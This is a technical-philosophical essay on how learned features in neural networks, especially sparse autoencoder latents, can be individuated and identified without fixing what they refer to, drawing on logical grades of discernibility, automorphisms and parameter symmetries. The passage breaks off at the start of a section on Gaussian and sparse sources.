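# Individuating learned features in neural networks without fixing what they refer to

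## Features, labels and reference

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeated correction on examples. A language model is trained on one task, predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. No one specifies which distinctions the model should draw to do this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the model will learn to separate texts about the Golden Gate Bridge from texts about the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing so improves its predictions. Researchers call the resulting internal categories *features*. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to identify features and the computations that connect them.

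People usually name a feature as soon as they find it ("the Golden Gate feature"). The name implies both that this is a single feature and that it is about a certain bridge, but one can be true without the other. Emmett Bennett published a list of the signs of Linear B, an ancient Aegean script, in 1951, a year before Michael Ventris worked out how to read it. Bennett had to decide which shapes were variants of one sign and which were different signs without knowing what any of them stood for. Identifying features in a trained network is a similar problem, but there are more features than signs, and researchers don't agree on what counts as one feature.

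### Activation vectors and directions

Most current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. The network computes a list of $d$ numbers, called the activation vector $h$, at each layer and token position. Interpretability researchers most often study vectors from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

Some neurons each correspond to a single feature, but many do not. In the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In some parts of a network, the choice of coordinates is also arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that one can multiply a word embedding by an invertible matrix $M$ and apply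 $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow, which changes the coordinates but not what the model computes. Treating each coordinate there as a feature would make the features depend on that arbitrary choice.

Most work therefore models a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. On this picture, the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

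$$h \approx \sum_i f_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, separate a weak version (some concepts have directions) from a strong one (all concepts are best represented that way). The weak version has good support from probes and from experiments that add a direction to the activations and watch behaviour change. The strong version has counterexamples, among them features that spread over several dimensions. So "direction" is a useful model of a feature and a poor definition of one.

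### Superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. Superposition means using these directions to store more features than there are dimensions. This causes interference, in which reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A nonlinear reader takes the positive part of $h$ as the first feature and the positive part of $-h$ as the second. It fails only when both features are on, because then $h = 0$, just as when both are off. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the reader recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$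 of each feature's variance, or about 99 per cent at $p = 0.01$. The best linear reader recovers at most half, however rare the features are. Three features can similarly be stored in a plane, as vectors at 120 degrees to each other. Any one of them alone can be recovered exactly, but if all three are equally strong the vectors cancel, and no reader can distinguish this from all three being off. Whether a vector holds two distinguishable features thus depends partly on how it is read and on which combinations of features occur.

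Networks learn such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it represented four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it represented all five, as a pentagon.

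The researchers in that experiment knew the features because they had made them up. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, where superposition, as Barez and colleagues stress, remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because training can favour them even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, where firing for two of the features yields a lower prediction error than firing for one (about 0.7 against 0.8). But if the hypothesis is even roughly right, we cannot infer the number of features from the number of neurons or dimensions.

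### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for extracting candidate features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that trains on activation vectors from one place in the first. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The encoder comes first:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b).$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each of $M$ units, with $M$ usually much larger than $d$. Each row measures how well $h$ matches a pattern, the bias $b$ shifts the result, and $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero (the usual choice, ReLU, zeroes everything negative). The units are called latents, and a latent fires on an input when its entry in $z$ is above zero. Then the decoder rebuilds the vector:

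$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b'.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the columns together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the activations, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. It would be better to penalise the *number* of active latents, but that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. Training could reduce the sum without making the SAE any sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing the columns at length one.

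Other designs replace the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active latents. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and zeroes the rest. BatchTopK, a variant used in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), keeps the $B \cdot k$ largest across a batch of $B$ inputs, so $k$ is the average number kept per input. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, note that under a fixed limit a newly active latent must displace another, so a latent can become inactive on a text only because another latent's activation increased.

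The researcher chooses the dictionary size $M$, so it doesn't show how many features the network has. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. No term in the loss involves labels, the world, or what later layers do with $h$. A person or another model labels each latent afterwards by looking at the texts on which it fires and writing a description. A low loss also doesn't show that a dictionary is the only good one. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) class SAE training as evidence that some sparse basis reconstructs well, but its uniqueness still has to be established. SAEs that start from different random weights can learn different latents.

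A latent also has a direction and a firing pattern, which are easy to confuse. The direction is the decoder column, which the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The firing pattern is which inputs activate the latent and how strongly, and it depends on the encoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as the pair. Since the encoder and decoder have separate weights, two latents can have nearly the same direction but fire on different texts, or fire on the same texts but have different directions.

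The number of latents can differ from the number of features. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that latents which fire very often tend to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions, with each pair reconstructing one line in the residual stream. When they removed the subspace of these latents and trained new SAEs, few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that they come from the network and not the SAE. Because a latent's activation cannot go below zero, an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions, so each pair is quite possibly one feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) includes this possibility in its theory, which treats SAE training as a decision about how many latents to assign to each feature.

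### Four tasks

Suppose an SAE has latents A and B, and A fires on a sentence about tides while B does not. A and B must be different latents, because one latent can't both fire and not fire on the same sentence. We can tell this without knowing what either is about, and giving them the same name would not make them one latent. Determining in this way whether we have one latent or two is called *individuating* them. But if A and B had fired together on every sentence so far, that would not show they were the same latent, since they might still differ on the next sentence or in their directions.

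*Singling out* A is harder because it requires a condition that only A meets, and "fires on the sentence about tides" may be true of thirty latents. The number in "latent number 2,071" gives only A's position in the order of storage. Applying the same permutation to the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the entries of $b$ and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ changes that order but leaves the SAE's output $\hat{h}$ and its loss unchanged.

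A description of when a latent fires, such as "fires on text about the sea", is good if it lets us predict which new texts will activate the latent. Joshi and colleagues hold that automatic descriptions support only claims of this kind, since they separate the texts that activate a latent from those that do not without confirming what the latent does in the network. A good description also need not identify a single latent, because two latents may fit it equally well.

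The *reference* of A is what it stands for, if it stands for anything. A might stand for the sea, salt water, or the word "sea" and its usual neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. If horses cause a certain mental state, and cows sometimes cause it too on dark nights, the state could be about horses and occasionally mistaken, or about horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights and never mistaken. Both readings fit the same list of causes. Similarly, a list of the texts that activate a latent, however long, doesn't determine what the latent stands for.

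A researcher can also start with a meaning, without individuating any features. To find "refusal" in a model, for example, a researcher can look for a direction that pushes the model towards or away from refusing, and such directions exist. But Barez and colleagues warn that finding one does not show that it is the only structure in the network tied to refusal, or that it captures all of how the network represents refusal. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scale of claims about features. One level is recovering the directions themselves (up to order, sign and scale), and a researcher who can decode a feature's value or change behaviour by intervening on it has not necessarily reached that level.

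### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind have long distinguished the *vehicle* of a representation, which does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that "feature" is used for both. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples of both uses within a single paper, a 2020 study of image classifiers by Chris Olah and colleagues. On one page features are "connected by weights", which can only describe vehicles, and on another they are dog heads, which are content. Keeping the terms apart yields two research questions: whether a model represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things (content), and whether single neurons or other directions do the representing (vehicle).

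Identifying the features a network has learned does not establish what they refer to. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) draws here on the symbol grounding problem: even perfect internal consistency does not show that a system's symbols connect to anything outside it.

We cannot count vehicles while ignoring content entirely. Williams and colleagues define a vehicle as an internal component whose function is to encode content, so calling a direction a vehicle already assumes that it has some content. A firing pattern is also a relation to inputs. But we can individuate vehicles without deciding which content each one has. For example, we can use the fact that the sentence about tides activates A and leave open which property of that sentence, if any, A stands for.

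### What people mean by "feature"

The literature has not settled on a definition, and the choice decides what there is to count.

Some authors define features as functions of the input. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a feature is any function from texts to numbers, and it can exist without a model. Elhage and colleagues considered this definition but were unhappy with it because cat and car seem to be two features and "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture, yet all three are functions of the input. They also considered restricting the term to properties that humans understand, but this would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network had discovered and chemists had not. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

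Others put features in the network. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace of the representation space and treat whether it means anything as a separate, empirical question. This lets researchers postpone the question of meaning, but a space has infinitely many subspaces, so the definition can't be used to count features until someone adds a test for which subspaces matter. Barez and colleagues instead require a feature to predict, and causally affect, the expression of a human-interpretable concept. Fewer things qualify as features under this definition, but it excludes any direction that the network relies on and for which people have no concept.

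A third usage defines a feature as whatever the extraction method returns. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a feature is the activation of a single latent, so the number of features is roughly the number of latents the researcher chose. Bolik and colleagues avoid this by reserving "feature" for what the model itself operates on and "latent" for the learned direction that may or may not encode it. Their usage is safer because it allows for the SAE to be wrong.

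It does assume that there are facts about a network's features that one could get wrong. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and suggest that different decompositions may serve different purposes, as dividing a body into cells or into organs does in biology. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the recurrence of similar features across models was evidence for the first view.

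This raises three questions. How can anyone tell features apart by logic, statistics or experiment before the features have labels? How do features get their meanings, and what does a meaning add that the network's structure did not already fix? And what follows from two features being indiscernible when the vocabulary, meaning the properties and relations available for describing them, is poor? Joshi and colleagues give an example relevant to the third question, in which one of two iron filings is magnetised. Someone who can only look at the filings, weigh them and pick them up cannot tell them apart, but someone with a magnet can.

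## Telling things apart without names or descriptions

Latents A and B had to be different because A fired on the sentence about tides and B did not. That inference relies on a principle that almost nobody disputes, the *indiscernibility of identicals*: if $a$ and $b$ are the same thing, then whatever is true of $a$ is true of $b$. A single difference is therefore enough to show that there are two things. The converse is the *identity of indiscernibles*, a principle associated with Leibniz. It states that if $a$ and $b$ have all the same properties, then they are the same thing:

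$$\forall F\,(Fa \leftrightarrow Fb) \rightarrow a = b.$$

Anyone who concludes that two latents are one because they match on every measurement is relying on something like the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that things with all the same properties are the same thing. Philosophers dispute this principle.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a property. In Black's (1952) dialogue *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, one speaker offers a proof that any two things $a$ and $b$ differ in at least one property, since only $a$ has the property of being identical with $a$. The other speaker replies that this just repeats that $a$ and $b$ are different. According to Wörner (2021), in *On making a difference*, many philosophers have held that the identity of indiscernibles is either trivially true or non-trivial but false, depending on how one defines discernibility.

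It helps to choose a vocabulary first. In *Identity and Discernibility in Philosophy and Logic*, Ladyman, Linnebo and Pettigrew separate the philosophical question of whether a formal language is adequate for describing the world from the mathematical question of which things are discernible in that language. For features, the vocabulary consists of whatever researchers can measure, such as firing rates and angles between directions, plus logical words like "and", "not" and "there is". It excludes names, because a name for $a$ would bring back the trivial proof.

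### Three grades of discernibility

The logician W. V. Quine set out several ways of telling two things apart in a 1976 article, *Grades of Discriminability*. Two things $a$ and $b$ are *absolutely discernible* if some condition $\varphi(x)$ on a single thing is true of $a$ and false of $b$. Caulton and Butterfield (2011), in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, give the example "is spherical", which separates a ball from a die. The condition may also involve other things, as long as it does not name them. Their other example is "is admired by every man", which they treat as true of Cleopatra and false of Caesar.

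Two things $a$ and $b$ are *relatively discernible* if some condition $\varphi(x, y)$ is true of $(a, b)$ but not of $(b, a)$. Given only the order of the integers, 3 and 5 are relatively discernible, because $x < y$ is true of $(3, 5)$ but not of $(5, 3)$. *Identity and indiscernibility* (Ketland, 2011) shows that they are not absolutely discernible. Every integer has infinitely many integers below it and infinitely many above, and no condition on a single integer separates one from another.

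Two things $a$ and $b$ are *weakly discernible* if some $\varphi(x, y)$ is true of $(a, b)$ but not of $(a, a)$. For example, "is a sibling of" weakly discerns any two siblings, because nobody is their own sibling. Ketland proves that whenever two things are weakly discernible, the vocabulary can express a relation that holds between them and that nothing bears to itself. "Is different from" is such a relation, but we have to exclude it because it would make any two things weakly discernible.

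Absolute discernibility implies relative discernibility, because if $\varphi(x)$ is true of $a$ and false of $b$, then "$\varphi(x)$ and not $\varphi(y)$" is true of $(a, b)$ and false of $(b, a)$. Relative discernibility implies weak discernibility. Suppose $\varphi(x, y)$ is true of $(a, b)$ and false of $(b, a)$. If $\varphi(x, y)$ is false of $(a, a)$, it weakly discerns $a$ and $b$. If it is true of $(a, a)$, then "not $\varphi(y, x)$" weakly discerns them. Neither implication holds in reverse.

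Singling out $a$ requires it to be absolutely discernible from every other thing, though the condition that distinguishes it may differ each time. Joining those conditions with "and" gives a description that only $a$ meets. This always works when there are finitely many things, as in a dictionary, but with infinitely many, the description might never end. To individuate $a$ and $b$, however, weak discernibility is enough.

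### Two spheres and two square roots

The best-known example of two things that nobody can single out is also from Black's dialogue. One speaker imagines a universe containing only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same temperature, colour and so on. If the spheres are two miles apart, each is two miles from a sphere, and they share every other property too. When the second speaker begins "Consider one of the spheres, *a*", the first asks which one. A visitor could mark or name one of the spheres, but then the universe would no longer contain only the two spheres.

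Black's sceptical speaker takes this to refute the identity of indiscernibles, and it does if only absolute differences count. But each sphere is two miles from the other and not from itself, so they are weakly discernible. Caulton and Butterfield think that Black was unaware of this kind of discernibility. Muller (2015), in *The Rise of Relationals*, adds that Black did know about spatial relations, but rejected them because they could not give each sphere its own individuality. Black was right that we cannot use distance to tell which sphere is which, but we may still be able to use it to establish that there are two.

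The number $-1$ has two square roots, $i$ and $-i$, and they form a similar pair. Any condition on a single number that uses only addition and multiplication is true of both or of neither. The relation "adds up to zero with" still discerns them weakly, because it holds between $i$ and $-i$ but not between $i$ and itself: $i + (-i) = 0$, while $i + i = 2i$. The vocabulary needs no name for zero, because zero is the only number $z$ with $z + z = z$. Drawing $i$ above the horizontal axis and $-i$ below it is a convention. Every theorem of algebra would read the same if everyone had always used the letter $i$ for the other root.

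### Automorphisms

We can use automorphisms to prove that no condition separates $i$ from $-i$, even though there are infinitely many conditions to try. An automorphism reshuffles the members of a structure, one to one, while preserving all its properties and relations. Replacing every complex number $p + qi$ with $p - qi$ is an automorphism, because correct sums and products remain correct. It swaps $i$ with $-i$. In the universe of the two spheres, a half-turn about the midpoint swaps the spheres.

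If some automorphism takes $a$ to $b$, then $a$ and $b$ are not absolutely discernible. Caulton and Butterfield prove this by breaking a complex condition down into simpler ones. By definition, the basic properties and relations hold of things exactly when they hold of the things the automorphism takes them to. Joining conditions with "and" or putting "not" in front of them can't introduce a difference. Neither can adding "there is a $z$ such that", because if some $z$ makes the condition true of $a$, then the thing the automorphism takes $z$ to makes it true of $b$.

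To rule out relative discernibility, an automorphism has to swap $a$ and $b$. Adding 1 to every integer takes 3 to 4, which shows that 3 and 4 are not absolutely discernible, but it takes 4 to 5, so it does not rule out relative discernibility. No automorphism can rule out weak discernibility, because automorphisms take different things to different things and so cannot take the pair $(a, b)$ to $(a, a)$.

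Both cases occur in an example from Button's *Grades of Discrimination*, which has four points in a ring with an arrow from each point to the next.

$$1 \rightarrow 2 \rightarrow 3 \rightarrow 4 \rightarrow 1$$

Rotating the ring by one step takes any point to its neighbour, so we can't single any of them out. Neighbours are relatively discernible, because the arrow between them goes only one way. Opposite points, such as 1 and 3, are only weakly discernible, because a half-turn swaps them.

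If a structure is finite and the language includes the identity sign, then some condition absolutely separates $a$ from $b$ whenever no automorphism takes $a$ to $b$. We can construct this condition by writing a complete description of the structure with $x$ in the place of $a$. The description states how many things there are, what properties each has, and how they relate to each other and to $x$. If $b$ also satisfied it, we could pair the things that fit the description when $x$ is $a$ with those that fit it when $x$ is $b$, and this pairing would be an automorphism taking $a$ to $b$.

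The identity sign matters because descriptions sometimes need it to count things. Suppose $a$ has an arrow to one thing, and $b$ has arrows to two things that are exactly alike. No automorphism takes $a$ to $b$, but no condition separates them unless the language can say "two *different* things". Finiteness matters too. Button describes a structure made of two infinite clusters, in which each point is joined to all the others in its cluster and to nothing else. One cluster is countable and the other is uncountable, and therefore larger. No automorphism takes a point in one to a point in the other, because the clusters would have to be the same size. Yet points in both clusters satisfy the same conditions in the language, since formulas of this kind cannot express the difference between two infinite sizes.

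A dictionary has finitely many latents, so the infinite case does not arise. If we can't find an absolute difference between two latents, either we haven't looked hard enough or an automorphism takes one to the other.

### Four features

Suppose a network has four features, and we can measure only the share of tokens on which each feature fires and the cosine of the angle between any two features' directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and $-1$ if they are opposite.

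| Feature | Fires on | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Cosine with C | Cosine with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 2% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 5% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.4 |
| D | 5% | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1 |

The letters are for our convenience and are not part of the vocabulary. We can single out A and B without knowing what either feature is about. A is the feature that fires on 10 per cent of tokens, and B is the one that fires on 2 per cent. We could also use cosines instead of firing rates, since only A has cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with other features, and only B has cosines of 0.3 and 0.2.

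C and D are harder to tell apart. They fire equally often, C has the same cosine with A as D does, and the same holds for B. Their cosine with each other is the same in either order. Swapping them therefore leaves every entry in the table correct, so the swap is an automorphism, and C and D are not absolutely or even relatively discernible in this vocabulary. They are still two features, because any direction has a cosine of 1 with itself and the cosine of C and D is $-0.4$.

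Adding more features does not always let us tell C and D apart. Suppose we add a feature E that fires on 1 per cent of tokens and has a cosine of 0.25 with C and 0 with D. If no other feature fires that rarely, we can identify C as the feature whose cosine with E is 0.25. But suppose we also add a feature F that fires equally rarely, has a cosine of 0.25 with D and 0 with C, and is otherwise like E. Swapping C with D alone no longer preserves everything, but swapping E with F as well does. We could describe C as the feature close to E, but we could identify E only as the feature close to C.

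With the original four features, one measurement that is asymmetric between C and D would be enough to tell them apart. Some measurements look asymmetric but are not for this pair. For example, the share of C's firings on which D also fires equals the share of D's firings on which C also fires, because both are the rate at which the two fire together divided by 5 per cent, the firing rate of each. Order in the text is a better candidate. Suppose that 12 per cent of C's firings come on the token straight after a firing of D, but only 3 per cent of D's come straight after a firing of C. Swapping C and D then changes the measurements, and no other automorphism moves either feature, so we can single out C as the feature that follows another 5 per cent feature on 12 per cent of its firings.

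An asymmetric relation did not have this effect in the ring of four points, because each point there had one arrow in and one arrow out. Asymmetry lets us single things out only if it leaves no automorphism that moves them. Whether C and D are absolutely discernible thus depends on what we can measure, and a different vocabulary could change the answer.

### What names add

Software that stores a dictionary gives every latent a number, which works as a name. Ladyman and colleagues proved a result that explains what these names do: two things are weakly discernible in a language without names exactly when they are absolutely discernible in the same language with a name for every object. (Neither language may use the identity sign here, since "is identical with C" would separate C from everything else at once.)

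One direction is easy to see. "Has cosine $-0.4$ with" discerns C and D weakly. If we have a name for C, we can turn this into a condition on one thing, "has cosine $-0.4$ with C", which is true of D and false of C. For the other direction, suppose that a condition using names, $\psi(x, c)$, is true of $a$ and false of $b$. Replace the name with "there is a $z$" to get

$$\theta(x, y) = \exists z\,\big(\psi(x, z) \wedge \neg\psi(y, z)\big).$$

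This is true of $(a, b)$, because $c$ is such a $z$. It is never true of $(a, a)$, because nothing can both meet and fail to meet the same condition. So $\theta$ weakly discerns $a$ and $b$ without using names.

The same authors show that weak discernibility is the most discerning nontrivial relation of its kind. *Weak Discernibility*, a post on a logic blog, explains this in terms of reflexive relations, which are relations that everything bears to itself. Identity is the smallest reflexive relation, and failing to be weakly discernible is the smallest one that the vocabulary can define. If two different things are not even weakly discernible, the vocabulary cannot be used to tell them apart.

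Numbering the features in a dictionary can therefore make them look easier to single out than they are. Suppose two researchers each receive the table of four features, but with the last two rows and columns possibly in a different order. Both can write "D is the feature with cosine $-0.4$ to C". They will agree on every sentence of this kind, but they cannot tell from their tables whether they use "C" for the same feature.

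Coordinates can act as hidden names. Muller considers placing one of Black's spheres at the origin of a coordinate system, so that "lies at (0, 0, 0)" is true of one sphere and false of the other. Muller rejects this way of discerning them because we choose the origin, and shifting the coordinates would change which sphere fits the condition. Where a network's activation space has no preferred coordinates, "has a positive first entry" fails to tell features apart for the same reason. Cosines are safer because rotating the coordinates doesn't change them, although other changes of coordinates can.

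### Does weak discernibility assume what it should prove?

Bertrand Russell objected in 1903 that a "difference of relation presupposes two distinct terms" and so cannot ground their distinctness. French and Krause, and later Hawley, made similar objections to weak discernibility. Muller works through the argument with Black's spheres, which an imaginary traveller in the dialogue names Castor and Pollux. To show that the spheres are weakly discernible, we point out that Castor is two miles from Pollux and not two miles from Castor. But this presupposes that "Castor" and "Pollux" name different spheres. If they named the same sphere, both statements would be about that sphere's distance from itself, and they could not both be true.

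Muller discusses the philosopher Robert Adams's suggestion that we could redescribe Black's universe of two spheres as containing a single sphere, in a space so tightly curved that a traveller who left it in a straight line would arrive back at it after two diameters. The trip would look the same to the traveller whether there were one sphere or two. Caulton and Butterfield note that in a closed space a thing can be at a non-zero distance from itself, so "is a mile away from" would not discern anything. We have to know that space is not closed in this way before we can use distance to discern the spheres, and it is hard to see how we could know this without already knowing how many spheres there are.

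Muller replies that the objection conflates separate questions about how many things there are, how anyone could find out, and whether, if there are two, they also differ in some quality or relation. In Black's case, the description of the universe specifies that there are two spheres, and weak discernibility concerns whether they differ. Taking the number as given when asking about the difference is not circular, since a counterexample to the identity of indiscernibles requires two things to begin with.

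This seems right about the charge of circularity. Muller also holds that the distance between the spheres *grounds* their being two. Russell's objection still has some force against that claim, because a relation that needs two things to hold between is an odd candidate for what makes them two. But we can count things without knowing what, if anything, grounds their number. Black's sceptical speaker gives the example of two similar magnetic poles very close together, which produce a characteristic field. The field is evidence that there are two poles even if we can't examine them separately.

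Directions in a network are easier to tell apart than spheres. There is no equivalent of curved space, because every direction has, by definition, a cosine of 1 with itself. Suppose we have two labels, "C" and "D", and leave open whether they belong to the same direction. If we then measure a cosine of $-0.4$, there must be two directions, since one direction would have given 1. This argument uses only the indiscernibility of identicals, which nobody in the debate rejects.

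Two latents can have the same direction and fire on different texts, so a cosine of 1 would not show that they were one latent. Two latents can even match completely. In an SAE that uses ReLU, we can replace a latent with two copies that have the same decoder column but half the encoder weights and half the bias. Each copy fires on the same inputs as the original, half as strongly. Together they add as much to the reconstruction and the sparsity penalty as the original did, so the loss stays the same. No measurement on the SAE can distinguish the two copies except by their places in storage, and hardly anyone would conclude that the network had gained a feature.

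The opposed pairs of latents that Sun and Stolfo found are a less artificial case. The two latents in a pair are easy to tell apart by their directions, but they may well represent one feature. So even when we can tell latents apart, we need a separate reason to think the SAE has divided the activations correctly before we can count features.

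## When a set of features is uniquely determined

If two people train SAEs on the same layer and get different matrices, they may have found different features or written the same features in different ways. A model is identifiable if the data allow only one solution, up to trivial changes such as reordering the features. If SAEs were identifiable, we would have some reason to trust how a dictionary divides the activations. But we need to know which changes are trivial before we can use this definition.

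### Reordering and rescaling

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$, $b_j$ is its bias and $a_j$ holds its outgoing weights. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so we can renumber the units as long as each one keeps its own weights. This does not make the units indiscernible, as an automorphism would, because each unit takes its properties with it to its new number.

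We can also rescale a unit. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so we can multiply $w_j$ and $b_j$ by $c$ and divide $a_j$ by $c$ without changing the function. For example, a unit with $w = 2$, $b = -1$ and $a = 3$ contributes $3 \times 1 = 3$ at $x = 1$. With $c = 2$, these values become 4, $-2$ and 1.5, and the unit still contributes $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that reordering units works for any activation function, but this rescaling fails for some, such as sigmoid and tanh.

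*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats networks that differ only by reordering and positive rescaling as equivalent, and examines when the function determines the weights up to these changes. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) list several other weight changes that preserve the function, including splitting a unit into copies and adding groups of units whose contributions cancel. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) notes that the list of known changes may be incomplete.

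Rescaling can change measurements that seem to describe the network's computation. Suppose two hidden units have activations $(1, 1)$ on input P, $(1, 0)$ on input Q and $(0, 1)$ on input R. P's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the others. If we triple the first unit's activations and divide its outgoing weights by three, the vectors become $(3, 1)$, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. P now has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with Q and 0.32 with R, although the network computes the same function. Theiss and colleagues constructed networks that computed the same function but whose tables of similarities between inputs were nearly uncorrelated. They also proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest norm makes the similarities unique.

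The latents of an SAE can be rescaled in the same way. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) uses SAEs in which a latent outputs zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold $\theta$. Dividing the latent's encoder weights and bias by $\theta$, multiplying its decoder column by $\theta$ and setting the threshold to 1 leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Fixing every decoder column at length one removes this freedom, but that length is a convention and doesn't indicate how important the features are.

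### Rotating the residual stream

We can't rotate the activations of a ReLU layer in this way, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream is different. Each block of a transformer reads from it by multiplying by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the result of another matrix multiplication. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that we can replace every vector $h$ in the stream with $Qh$, where $Q$ is any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection), if we adjust the weights to compensate:

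1. We multiply the embeddings by $Q$, so the stream starts as $Qh$.
2. We replace the matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ with which a block reads the stream by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$. Since $Q^\top Q = I$, the block receives $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q h = W_{\text{in}}h$, exactly as before.
3. We replace the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ with which it writes by $QW_{\text{out}}$, so that its contribution has the same rotation as the rest of the stream.
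4. We multiply the final matrix, which turns the stream into predictions, by $Q^\top$ on the side that reads the stream.

Transformers also normalise the stream before each block. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotation preserves this quantity, so we can rotate before or after normalising and get the same result. An arbitrary invertible matrix would stretch some vectors more than others, and the normalisation would not cancel this. LayerNorm, another common method, first subtracts the mean of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this treats the direction in which all entries are equal differently from the others, so we can't apply every rotation directly. But subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication, so Ashkboos and colleagues absorb it into the neighbouring weights, which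 leaves an equivalent model that uses RMSNorm.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested random rotations on a model with about 200 million parameters. The rotations changed its loss much less than training from a different random seed did. But the original coordinates were unusual compared with randomly chosen ones. In a standard version of the model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. The researchers suspected Adam, a training algorithm that sets a separate step size for each weight. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this, since models trained with plain gradient descent did not show the effect.

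A direction with extreme values keeps them after rotation, although it no longer lies along a coordinate axis, so we could identify it by those values. The number of coordinates is also partly a choice. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that a rectangular version of $Q$ can place the stream in a wider space without changing the function.

If we rotate an SAE's encoder and decoder along with the residual stream, every latent fires on the same inputs with the same strength. The table lists what each change preserves.

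| Change | Alters | Preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering units or latents | Their numbers | Firing rates, firing patterns, cosines |
| Positively rescaling a ReLU unit | How strongly it fires; similarities between inputs | Which inputs it fires on, its firing rate, the directions of its weights |
| Rotating the residual stream and its SAE | The coordinates of every direction | Firing rates, firing patterns on given inputs, cosines between directions |

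In *Position*, Glukhov (2026) argues from such symmetries that we can't tell from internal structure whether two trained models are the same until we state which differences to ignore. That requirement is reasonable, but it leaves plenty to compare. If two dictionaries for the same layer have different sets of pairwise cosines between their features, no reordering or rotation will turn one into the other.

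### Gaussian and sparse sources

Once we set these differences aside, whether the data determine the directions depends on how the features vary, as a small example shows.

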